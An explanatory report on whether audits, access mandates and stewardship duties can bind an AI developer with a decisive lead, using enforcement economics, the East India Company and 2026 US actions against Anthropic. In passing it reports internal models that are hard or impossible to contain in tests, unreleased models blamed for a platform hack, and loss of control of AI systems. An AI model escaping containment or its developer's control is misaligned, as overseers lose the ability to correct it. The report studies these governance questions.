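# Why checks that depend on enforcers may fail against a developer with a decisive AI advantage

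## What is the argument, and which checks does it concern?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Only a handful of companies can afford to build one, and they keep some of their strongest models in-house or share them only with chosen partners. Researchers, officials and some of the companies have looked for ways to give outsiders some control over these models, through rights to inspect or use them and duties to run the company for the benefit of others. These arrangements restrain a company only while somebody can make it comply, and a company with a large enough lead in AI might reach a position where nobody can.

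Suppose a company has trained a model far ahead of every rival's and runs thousands of copies to write software, design experiments and plan its own business. The law of its home country entitles independent inspectors to examine the model and outside customers to buy the use of it, but the company turns the inspectors away. Ordinarily, the regulator would issue a fine. If the company did not pay, a judge would order it to let the inspectors in, and if it ignored the judge, officers would freeze its accounts or arrest its managers. Few companies let matters go that far, because they can foresee these consequences. Now suppose this company has good reason to think one of these steps would fail, perhaps because the government can no longer function without the model, or because the company would win any fight the government started. The inspectors have the same legal rights as before, but the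 company still keeps them out.

### Who holds a model, and who only uses it

A company's AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or copy it again. Customers usually don't have a copy. They send requests over a network to machines the company controls, and the company can stop answering them.

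In this report, the holder is a developer, or the people who control it, with a frontier model that others do not have. A withheld model is one that the holder uses internally or shares with selected partners, while keeping its full capabilities off the general market. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a current example, and it sets different levels of access for different customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the announcement of 5 November 2026, introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws in software and developing fixes. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, and opened it only to select customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work. By default, requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved. Most approved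 defenders instead get Daybreak Blue, a tier that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes as having general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. International Business Times notes that outsiders have so far verified little of this. This is common with withheld models, because most of what the public knows about their abilities comes from the developer.

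Other models are not released at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Her sources are anonymous, and the size of the gap is their judgement. Some of the work is public, though. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

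A company may also withhold a model because officials want it to. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, at the administration's request. Withholding a model is therefore not in itself a sign that a company has escaped government control, but it does mean that everyone else needs the company's cooperation to use the model.

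When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this with its R1 model in January 2025. If DeepSeek shut down, people who had downloaded R1 would still have it.

### Three kinds of check

An access mandate is a legal duty to let others use a model, or its outputs, on stated terms. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, proposes a broad mandate that would require a company to offer anyone paid access to any model it uses internally. This is meant to keep the company from privately pulling ahead of the rest of society. The company could comply by selling access or by giving up its own use of the model, and the second option matters when a model is too dangerous to sell. Either way, the company keeps the weights. Buyers get a service that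 lasts only as long as the company provides it or someone can force the company to.

An audit is an inspection of a developer's models, records or conduct by someone outside its management. Some audits have a legal basis, and others happen at the developer's invitation. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. An auditor needs the company to grant access and show its real model and records. Someone then has to act on the findings, which the auditor usually has no power to do.

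A stewardship rule is a duty, set in a charter, a trust or a law, to run a company or its model for the benefit of others. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its public share sale, describes an elaborate set of them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own entity, have 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters.

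How tightly this binds anyone is debatable. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special shares passing to someone with no commitment to the mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions. But someone has to enforce such provisions. If the trust removed a director who then refused to leave, it would have to ask a court to settle the matter, and the court would have to be able to enforce its ruling.

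The same holds for the other two kinds of check. Each relies on an enforcer (a court, regulator, state or group of states) that can penalize a holder for breaking the rule. A holder that weighs the consequences will comply as long as the penalty it expects is at least as large as its gain from refusing.

### How much of an advantage is enough

Discussions of runaway AI power often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its owner to take complete control of the world. This is a very high bar. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because domination may require a position that no present or future attack could overturn. The entry adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends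 on the circumstances. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The case against access mandates and audits depends only on a company having an advantage over enforcers, meaning a lead large enough to defeat the sanctions of those who could compel it. To turn inspectors away, a company has to withstand the inspectors and whoever backs them, but it doesn't need to dominate the world. A sceptic therefore can't set the case aside just by showing that world domination by a company is far-fetched.

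Even work on the stronger condition shows the gap between the two. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, includes a scenario in which a single company comes to produce more than half of the world's output, which Forethought considers plausible but unlikely. Well before that point, the company has to hold off its own government by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making officials over-reliant on its services. If it succeeded, it would have escaped much of the law's reach while other people still owned most of the world's factories.

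An advantage over enforcers can also be partial. A company might be rich enough to ignore any fine but still helpless if its power were cut off, or it might be beyond the reach of one country's courts while another country hosts its data centres. The advantage can be temporary too. A few months beyond anyone's control could be long enough to do something irreversible, even if rivals later caught up. Because this condition is weaker, it supports a more modest conclusion. A company that meets it can break certain rules with impunity, which is alarming, but it doesn't follow that the company could go on to govern anyone.

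### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Access mandates, audits and stewardship rules restrain a holder through an enforcer.
2. A large enough lead in AI gives the holder an advantage over enforcers, which ends their power to compel it.
3. So these checks fail when they matter most, when one holder is furthest ahead of everybody else.
4. Published weights are different, because copies stay in other hands whatever the holder does.

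Hardly anyone disputes that legal checks work through enforcers today, but people disagree about whether they always must. Cotra's other proposal is that companies train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train in something else. If that worked, part of the enforcement would be built into the model. She adds that both of her proposals would need a third party to verify compliance, so they would still depend partly on an outside enforcer.

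Most of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI could defeat enforcement. Cotra thinks it could, because a company a few months ahead when AI begins to do AI research might soon have systems that no state could defend itself against. Her forecast depends on how fast that research then goes. The record so far suggests otherwise. O'Brien reported that when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took both models offline. This is decent evidence about the balance of power in 2026, but we can infer little from it about a company with a much larger lead.

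The third step follows from the first two except for the words "when they matter most", which assume that the checks matter most once a developer has a large lead. The assumption has some support. Cotra observes that ChatGPT and Claude are at present fairly interchangeable, and while that lasts an access mandate adds little, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. The mandate becomes valuable as one company gains a lead, but the same lead makes that company more able to defy the mandate. On the other hand, much of the harm that an audit could prevent might come earlier. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Their developer could not have defied a court, and an audit that caught the danger beforehand would have been useful. Someone who cares mainly about accidents of that sort can accept the first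 two steps and still think that most of the checks' benefit comes before they fail.

Once thousands of people have copied a model's published weights, nobody can recall them. This may not help, though, because the worry is about a model the developer has kept private, and the copies are only of the one it chose to publish.

### The holder need not be malicious

The four steps do not require the developer to have bad intentions. The company in the opening case might turn the inspectors away because it believes they would leak the weights to a hostile government, or refuse to sell its model because the model would help criminals. The debate Mills describes about keeping future models internal began largely from fears about safety, but keeping them internal would still leave a few organisations with sole possession of the most capable systems. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping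 a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A well-meaning company with a decisive advantage may comply with every rule. But if it could refuse without consequence, everyone else is protected only by its good will, which can change with a new chief executive or a bad quarter. The argument is therefore about whether anyone could stop the company, whatever its management's intentions. It assumes that the company controls its own model. Mills's sources describe internal models that are difficult or even impossible to contain in tests, and a court order to a company achieves little if the company cannot control the system. Cotra treats this loss of control as a further danger and argues that the situation would be extremely precarious even without it.

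People who resist the conclusion have three replies. Advocates of open weights treat the fourth step as a remedy, because society depends less on making any one company obey if enough capable models are already in public hands. Others concede that a company with a large enough lead could not be forced to accept new rules, so before the lead exists they want to build checks that would survive it into the company's charter or the model's training. The third reply is to find an enforcer that the company cannot outgrow. Several states acting under a treaty might be strong enough where one is too weak, and a chip that stops working without a fresh licence would impose a sanction without a court having to send officers.

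## What makes a rule binding on an AI developer?

The EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to demand documents and test the models itself. If the developer of a frontier model refused, the office would notice the breach immediately. But if the developer gave the office a weaker model than the one it uses, the office might find out only if an employee told it.

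Once the Commission knows of a breach, it can order the developer to comply and fine it. The developer can ask the EU's courts to cancel the fine. If it loses and still doesn't pay, the Commission can't seize its assets itself. Under the EU treaties, the authorities of a member state enforce the fine through their own procedures, so a court officer in Dublin, for example, would have to find and seize a bank account or building that belongs to the company.

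American federal judges also depend on the US Marshals Service to carry out their orders. The service belongs to the Justice Department, whose head the president appoints. A judge can order a manager jailed for contempt of court, but marshals have to make the arrest.

Officers who want to stop a model from running also need help from other companies. Many developers rent computers from a cloud provider, and the simplest way to stop them is for the provider to close their accounts. If a developer owns its data centre, a power company could cut off its electricity. These companies have their own interests. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic with computing and own part of it.

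Any of these people might fail to act, and small doubts about each one add up. Suppose a sanction needs five decisions: a judge grants the order, an agency head assigns officers, a bank freezes the accounts, a cloud provider shuts off rented servers, and a power company disconnects a building. If each has a 98% chance, independently of the others, all five happen about 90% of the time. If each chance falls to 63%, all five happen only about 10% of the time. Enforcement could therefore fail most of the time even though each participant would probably do their part.

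The calculation is too pessimistic because enforcers usually have alternatives. If the power company refuses to act, the cloud provider may be enough. It is also too optimistic because the five decisions aren't independent, and a bank that sees the government hesitate will probably hesitate as well. There is little recent evidence on how the later steps would go against a frontier developer. When the US export controls of June 2026 reached Anthropic, the company took the two models offline itself, so officials did not have to attempt those steps.

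### What a fine can and cannot do

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will comply as long as

p × q × S ≥ G

where p is the chance that someone detects the breach, q is the chance that the authorities then carry out the sanction, S is the size of the sanction, and G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule.

The condition above is based on *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which the economist Gary Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders can have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits from other people, and the same could be true of a company with a large lead in AI. Becker used a single probability, that of conviction, which the condition splits in two because a company might lose its case and still suffer no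 penalty.

Under the AI Act, the fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is capped at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $60 billion faces at most $1.8 billion. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and the authorities have a 90% chance of collecting the fine, the expected cost of a breach is 0.5 × 0.9 × $1.8 billion, or $810 million. If the chance of collecting falls to 10%, the expected cost falls to $90 million. A company that stood to gain $500 million from the breach would obey in the first case but not in the second. It would stop obeying once the chance of collecting fell below about 56%.

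Lawmakers could raise the fine to restore the original deterrent, but no fine is large enough if q is zero. If q is 0.1, the fine would have to be nine times as large, or $16.2 billion, which is 27% of the company's turnover. It's not clear that even this would work. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment, although he found no prominent theory that explained why. A huge fine might also lower q, since the company would have more reason to fight it and officials would have more reason to settle.

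Fines can also fail when the state is in full control. Even if the authorities are certain to detect a breach and collect the money, a $1.8 billion fine doesn't deter a breach worth $5 billion, and sole use of a much better model might well be worth that. So a developer that breaks a rule despite the fine isn't necessarily too powerful for the state to control, since lawmakers may have set the fine too low.

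Delay also matters, because the developer's gain grows while the case goes on. If refusing inspectors is worth $100 million a month, an expected penalty of $0.81 billion equals about eight months of gains. A developer that can keep the case in court for two years therefore gains more than it expects to pay.

Injunctions and seizures are meant to prevent or end a breach rather than charge for it. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a seizure takes away property that the company needs to carry on. Once officers have taken the servers, it no longer matters how much the company would have paid to keep using them. So after someone has detected the breach, only q matters, not S or G. This makes injunctions and seizures the better tools against a developer with an enormous amount to gain. But if a court backs an injunction only with daily fines, the company can pay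 them and continue the breach, and a seizure can come too late if the company has already copied its model to machines in another country.

The condition is a simplification. It treats an even chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, and it treats the company as a single person. A chief executive who might go to prison could obey a rule that the shareholders would prefer to break. Some managers obey the law because they think they should, without making this calculation.

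### Why officials and companies carry out sanctions

So far q has been a fixed number, but it depends on the decisions of judges, marshals and bankers, who also consider what they stand to lose. In *The republic of beliefs*, Kaushik Basu argues that the method used in much of the economics of law is flawed in how it treats these people. As he explains in ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish*, the traditional approach assumed that police, tax officers and judges would do what the law required, like robots. In fact they have aims of their own, so he asks why a law, which is only "ink on paper", should have any effect at all.

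Basu argues that a law works by changing what people expect of one another. A driver slows down because she expects a ticket. The traffic officer writes tickets because he expects trouble from his superiors if he doesn't, and they expect trouble from theirs. If these expectations disappeared, the law would still be in the statute book, but nobody would slow down. Basu traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1742 that a tyrant is only one man, so his power must rest on what other people believe. Such beliefs can also support bad rules. People who don't believe in caste may follow its rules for fear of ostracism, and those who would ostracise them may be acting from the same fear.

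The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) applied a similar idea to rulers in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. To explain why officials respect citizens' rights, he treated policing those rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can get away with mistreating one group if the others put up with it, but has much more to fear if they all resist. Coordination is hard because citizens want different things and a given abuse affects them differently. Limits on a ruler last only if respecting them is in the ruler's own interest, which is the case when the ruler expects citizens to resist together.

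A developer with a large lead could be in the ruler's position, and its potential enforcers in the citizens'. A bank that freezes the developer's accounts while everyone else does nothing loses a client and makes a powerful enemy. If other banks, the cloud providers and the government also act, each of them is fairly safe. It can be stable for all of them to act or for none of them to, because each is doing what makes sense given what it expects the others to do.

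Secrecy makes coordination harder. James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) models citizens who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel. Each judges the ruler by private and unreliable evidence, such as their own welfare, so they struggle to coordinate and sometimes rebel when they shouldn't. Outsiders' knowledge of a withheld model is also private and unreliable. A regulator may have read a confidential report while a cloud provider has seen only a spike in electricity use. A published audit could help by giving them all the same evidence and letting each of them know that the others have seen it.

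The rule also has to be clear. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes the rule of law as an equilibrium, which lasts because people's institutions, beliefs and behaviour support each other. In this account, ordinary people do much of the punishing, for instance by refusing to deal with someone who breaks the rules. To do this together, they have to agree on what counts as a breach, so the rules must be public, stable and clear. A developer's engineers and customers are therefore possible enforcers too, since engineers can refuse to work and customers can leave. The account also suggests that people will enforce a rule like "let the inspectors in" more readily than one like "balance everyone's interests".

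In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who makes sure that enforcers do their jobs. Hurwicz pointed out that economists often study games in which players can make only legal moves. In what he called the true game, players can also cheat, and the rules are successfully enforced when cheating is less attractive than following them. Enforcement requires guards, and if those guards need guards of their own, the chain seems to go on forever.

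Hurwicz saw several ways to end the regress in which every guard needs another guard. Voters can throw out officials who fail to supervise their subordinates, which makes the voters guards of last resort. Some people, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, are honest themselves and have the power to keep others honest. Ambition can also motivate enforcement, as in his example of senior officials who ran a sting operation against bribe-taking subordinates partly because it helped their careers. Some punishments need no guard, like the spikes that slash a driver's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park, though Hurwicz thought these were perhaps the least important. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle, provided that each guard's watching actually keeps the next one honest. If all three relied on one developer's AI to do the watching, that developer would be well placed to mislead them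 all.

If these accounts are right, q could change quickly for reasons that have little to do with force. A developer could gain an advantage over enforcers well before it could win a physical fight, because each official came to expect the others to back down. Likewise, a very capable developer might keep obeying for a long time if it expected everyone else to act together. But these theories are about rulers, citizens and badly enforced laws, and nobody has tested whether banks and cloud providers would behave this way towards an AI company.

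### Access: the right to buy and the right to a copy

Cotra proposes that companies sell any model they use internally. This rule would be fairly easy to police if outsiders knew about every model, because a customer who was refused would notice at once and complain. But customers can't ask for a model they have never heard of. Employees would know about such a model, and so would an inspector who could see what was running on the company's servers, which helps explain why Cotra wants a third party to verify compliance. She doesn't say which authority would act on a breach or what the penalty would be.

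A company could also obey in form only. It could set a price that nobody would pay, allow each customer very few requests, or sell a version with so many safeguards that it was far less useful than the one its own staff had. Some of these restrictions would be justified, as OpenAI's limits on its cyber models probably are, so a regulator would have to decide which ones were excuses.

An order against Google gives some idea of how much work this takes. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search by paying more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default on phones. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its data with rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, "qualified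 competitors" would get parts of Google's search index (its database of web pages) and data on how people use the search engine. Fortune (2025) reported that the order left out advertising data, that the remedies would last six years, and that a technical committee would help enforce them.

Google must also let these rivals show its search results to their own users, an arrangement called syndication. Sumit Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, notes that a rival can use syndication for at most 40% of its queries in the first year and a smaller share later. He argues that the value of the whole package will depend on the price, the licence terms and how recent the data is. A developer that had to sell access to its best model could dispute all of these.

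Google has contested several of them in court. In January 2026 it asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing part of the order during its appeal, and said it would follow the rest, including a one-year limit on its default deals, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling*. Mehta refused in May, on the ground that Google faced no immediate harm because any sharing was still months away. The technical committee still had two empty seats, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask for a pause again. By October both sides were asking the appeals court to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.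 Google was also complaining to the trial court that the enforcers wanted more than the order allowed, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

If Google refused outright, its rivals would notice, the Justice Department and the states would go back to Mehta, and he could hold the company in contempt. Google has instead used the appeals and objections the law allows, and 21 months after the ruling against it, rivals still had no data. Search changes slowly enough that the data might still help them when they get it. A frontier developer with a lead of a year or so could obey every order and still finish using its lead before an access mandate took effect.

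The two parts of the order against Google also differ in what the company could take back. Syndication is a live service, so Google could cut off its rivals whenever it was willing to face the judge. The data is a one-time snapshot, and rivals would keep their copies whatever Google did later. Google asked for a pause because it could not recover its trade secrets if it won the appeal. The snapshot will go out of date, though, and Sharma stresses that rivals need recent data. Cotra's rule would give customers only the live service, so if the developer cut them off, they would keep just the work the model had already done for them.

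### Audits: being let in

Illinois's SB 315 is one of several state laws that rely mostly on developers to report on themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. He says such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. An outsider can easily see that a company has published nothing, but it's much harder to see that it has published something false or left out a model, unless an employee speaks up or something goes visibly wrong. A developer can therefore withhold the most important facts without openly refusing anyone.

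The penalties are also small next to a large developer's income. In California, the attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation. By the compliance condition, a fine of that size deters only breaches worth less than $1 million each, even if the state catches every breach and collects every fine. Any effect these laws have on the largest companies probably comes from embarrassment, staff who take legal duties seriously, and evidence that a later lawsuit could use.

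The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. It can ask for documents, appoint independent experts, and demand access to a model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or by other technical means. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Refusing the AI Office's requests is itself a ground for a fine. The AI Office would notice the refusal, the Commission would impose the fine, and the member states would collect it.

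A developer could respond by leaving Europe. The Commission's strongest order is to withdraw a model from the market, which would not threaten a company that had already done so. The company would lose its European revenue, and the Commission could still fine it, but member states could collect only from assets within their reach. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a developer never sells, because its duties apply mainly to models on the EU market. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, exempts some purely internal use, but under the same recital models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that kept its best model in-house, outside Europe, would have a reasonable argument that the AI Office had no authority to inspect it.

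Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has agreed to host, are almost the reverse. People working inside a company are well placed to notice when it shuts them out of a meeting or a system, so p is high. But their right to be there comes from the company's promise, not from a statute. If Anthropic took away their passes, they could resign and, as far as their contracts allowed, tell the public why. This could hurt a company that depends on its reputation with customers, staff and officials, but it would hurt much less if the company no longer depended on them. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for outside auditors, is also voluntary.

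Amodei himself thinks it is time for binding rules. He proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tests would be a legal requirement, and the government could block or reverse a model's release if the results were bad enough. The testers might be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, which is Hurwicz's second level of guards. But blocking a release does little about a model that its developer never meant to release. For such a model, the useful parts of the proposal are the testing and any legal penalty for refusing it.

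### Stewardship: who can sue for the public

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute never went to court. The board's authority had depended on employees and investors accepting it, and they soon expected one another to reject it.

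Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, depends on similar acceptance. The trustees would be the first to notice if the company ignored their choice of director, and Delaware's Court of Chancery would rule on the dispute. The ruling would work if banks, staff and business partners then took instructions only from the directors the court recognized. There is no fine to weigh against the gain, so the compliance condition would depend entirely on q.

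The directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit is harder to enforce. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over it, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the duty is supposed to protect therefore can't sue unless they also own stock. Stockholders who can sue must work out from company filings whether a decision about an unreleased model struck the right balance, and judges give directors a lot of room in such decisions. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they could also lawfully remove this check, leaving courts with nothing to enforce.

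OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials a larger part. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it needed to satisfy Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the change, on conditions. Under those conditions, the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

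OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes, so Jennings's office should know about formal changes before they happen. It is much less likely to learn that the safety committee has received poor information about an internal model, and OpenAI controls that information. Either office could sue if it found a breach. Both attorneys general are elected, so voters can punish them for ignoring a breach, as Hurwicz suggested, though probably few people choose an attorney general for their record on corporate governance.

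The attorneys general got these commitments while OpenAI needed something from them. Its investors wanted the new structure, and a lawsuit from either state could have held it up for years, so both attorneys general could impose conditions without winning a case or seizing anything. Now that OpenAI has its new structure, the attorneys general would have to go to court to enforce the conditions, and then rely on other people to carry out the judgment.

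## Can governments still compel frontier AI developers?

In the eighteenth century, the East India Company was harder for the British state to control than any AI developer is today. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, in 1757, and from 1765 it collected the taxes there. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give it as an early example of a private business with the powers of a state, noting that by the nineteenth century it had its own army, system of government and taxes. At its height the army was, by common estimates, about twice the size of Britain's.

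Orders from London had little effect on the East India Company's officers in India, who were about six months away by sea. Parliament still regained control of the Company in three main steps over 85 years.

Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy. A famine had devastated Bengal, wars had been expensive, and the directors had kept paying generous dividends. When they asked the government for help, Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and passed the Regulating Act, which put a governor-general and a council of four in charge in Bengal and provided for a royal court in Calcutta. The directors also had to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and military affairs, an early form of audit.

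The Act worked badly. Three of the four councillors fought the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for years, and ministers learned of decisions in India too late to act on them. In 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control, whose members included senior ministers. The Board could read the Company's papers and direct its government, army and revenue in India. The directors kept the trade and most of the appointments, which made the bargain easier to accept, but they still resisted. When they refused to pay for royal regiments that the government wanted to send to India, Parliament had to pass another act in 1788 to settle the dispute in the Board's favour.

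The Company also needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years. Parliament used the 1813 renewal to end most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India, and the 1833 renewal to end the Company's trading altogether. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled. The following year, the Government of India Act transferred the Company's territory and troops to the Crown.

Parliament never had to fight the East India Company because it controlled things the Company needed, such as loans and a legal monopoly, and the directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where courts could reach them and their property. Even a very large army didn't give the Company an advantage over enforcers. But Parliament was slow to act. It took its biggest steps when the Company was in trouble, and the people of Bengal lived with the results of the delay. An AI developer with a growing lead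 might never need a loan, and the lead might matter most in its first few months.

### Eighteen days in June

American officials were able to act much more quickly against Anthropic. On Friday 12 June 2026, the company announced that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The directive was in force the day Anthropic announced it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, so customers had little or no warning.

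The government didn't publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that officials had most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. This law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a letter requires no public notice, hearing or judge. Commerce has often sent them to chip exporters about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world and models that had previously needed no licence.

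Officials worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and common to other companies' models. Late in June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. As in 1773, officials got lasting commitments from a company while it needed something from them.

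Anthropic's obedience is consistent with a low q, the chance that the authorities carry out a sanction. By the compliance condition, a company obeys when q is at least G ÷ (p × S), and S was very large here. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) put its valuation at nearly $1 trillion. Suppose that open defiance would have cut this valuation by 5%, or $50 billion, and that keeping the models running for those 18 days was worth $1 billion. Since anyone could see whether the models were running, p was about 1. Anthropic would then have had reason to obey even if q was only 2%. If defiance had been worth $40 billion, q would have had to be at least 80% for Anthropic to have reason to obey.

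These figures are invented, apart from the valuation, and they leave out the managers, who could go to prison for wilfully breaking export controls. But they show how little we can learn about q from the episode. Anthropic must have thought there was some real chance of punishment, and it had a great deal to lose. A company with less to lose, or much more to gain, might have treated the same letter differently.

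Only the US government held this power. Its decision also cut off customers in Europe from both models, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon has pressured Anthropic for longer and achieved less. Because the dispute went to court, the public knows much more about it than about the export order. This account relies mostly on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

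Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce either limit itself. Once it had supplied a model, it could not see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down. The state was running the model and the limits existed only in a contract, so Anthropic would have needed a court to make the state obey them.

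On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since a company can't easily be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

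Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. That day the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several others had also cut off access.

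These officials acted on social media posts, before Hegseth had signed any formal designation. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 of a high q, at least for sanctions the government can carry out by itself. It also fits Basu's account of why officials enforce rules, since each could expect trouble from superiors for hesitating but not for obeying. Lin ruled six months later that the order was unlawful, but its legality had made little difference to what the officials could expect.

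### Two designations, two courts

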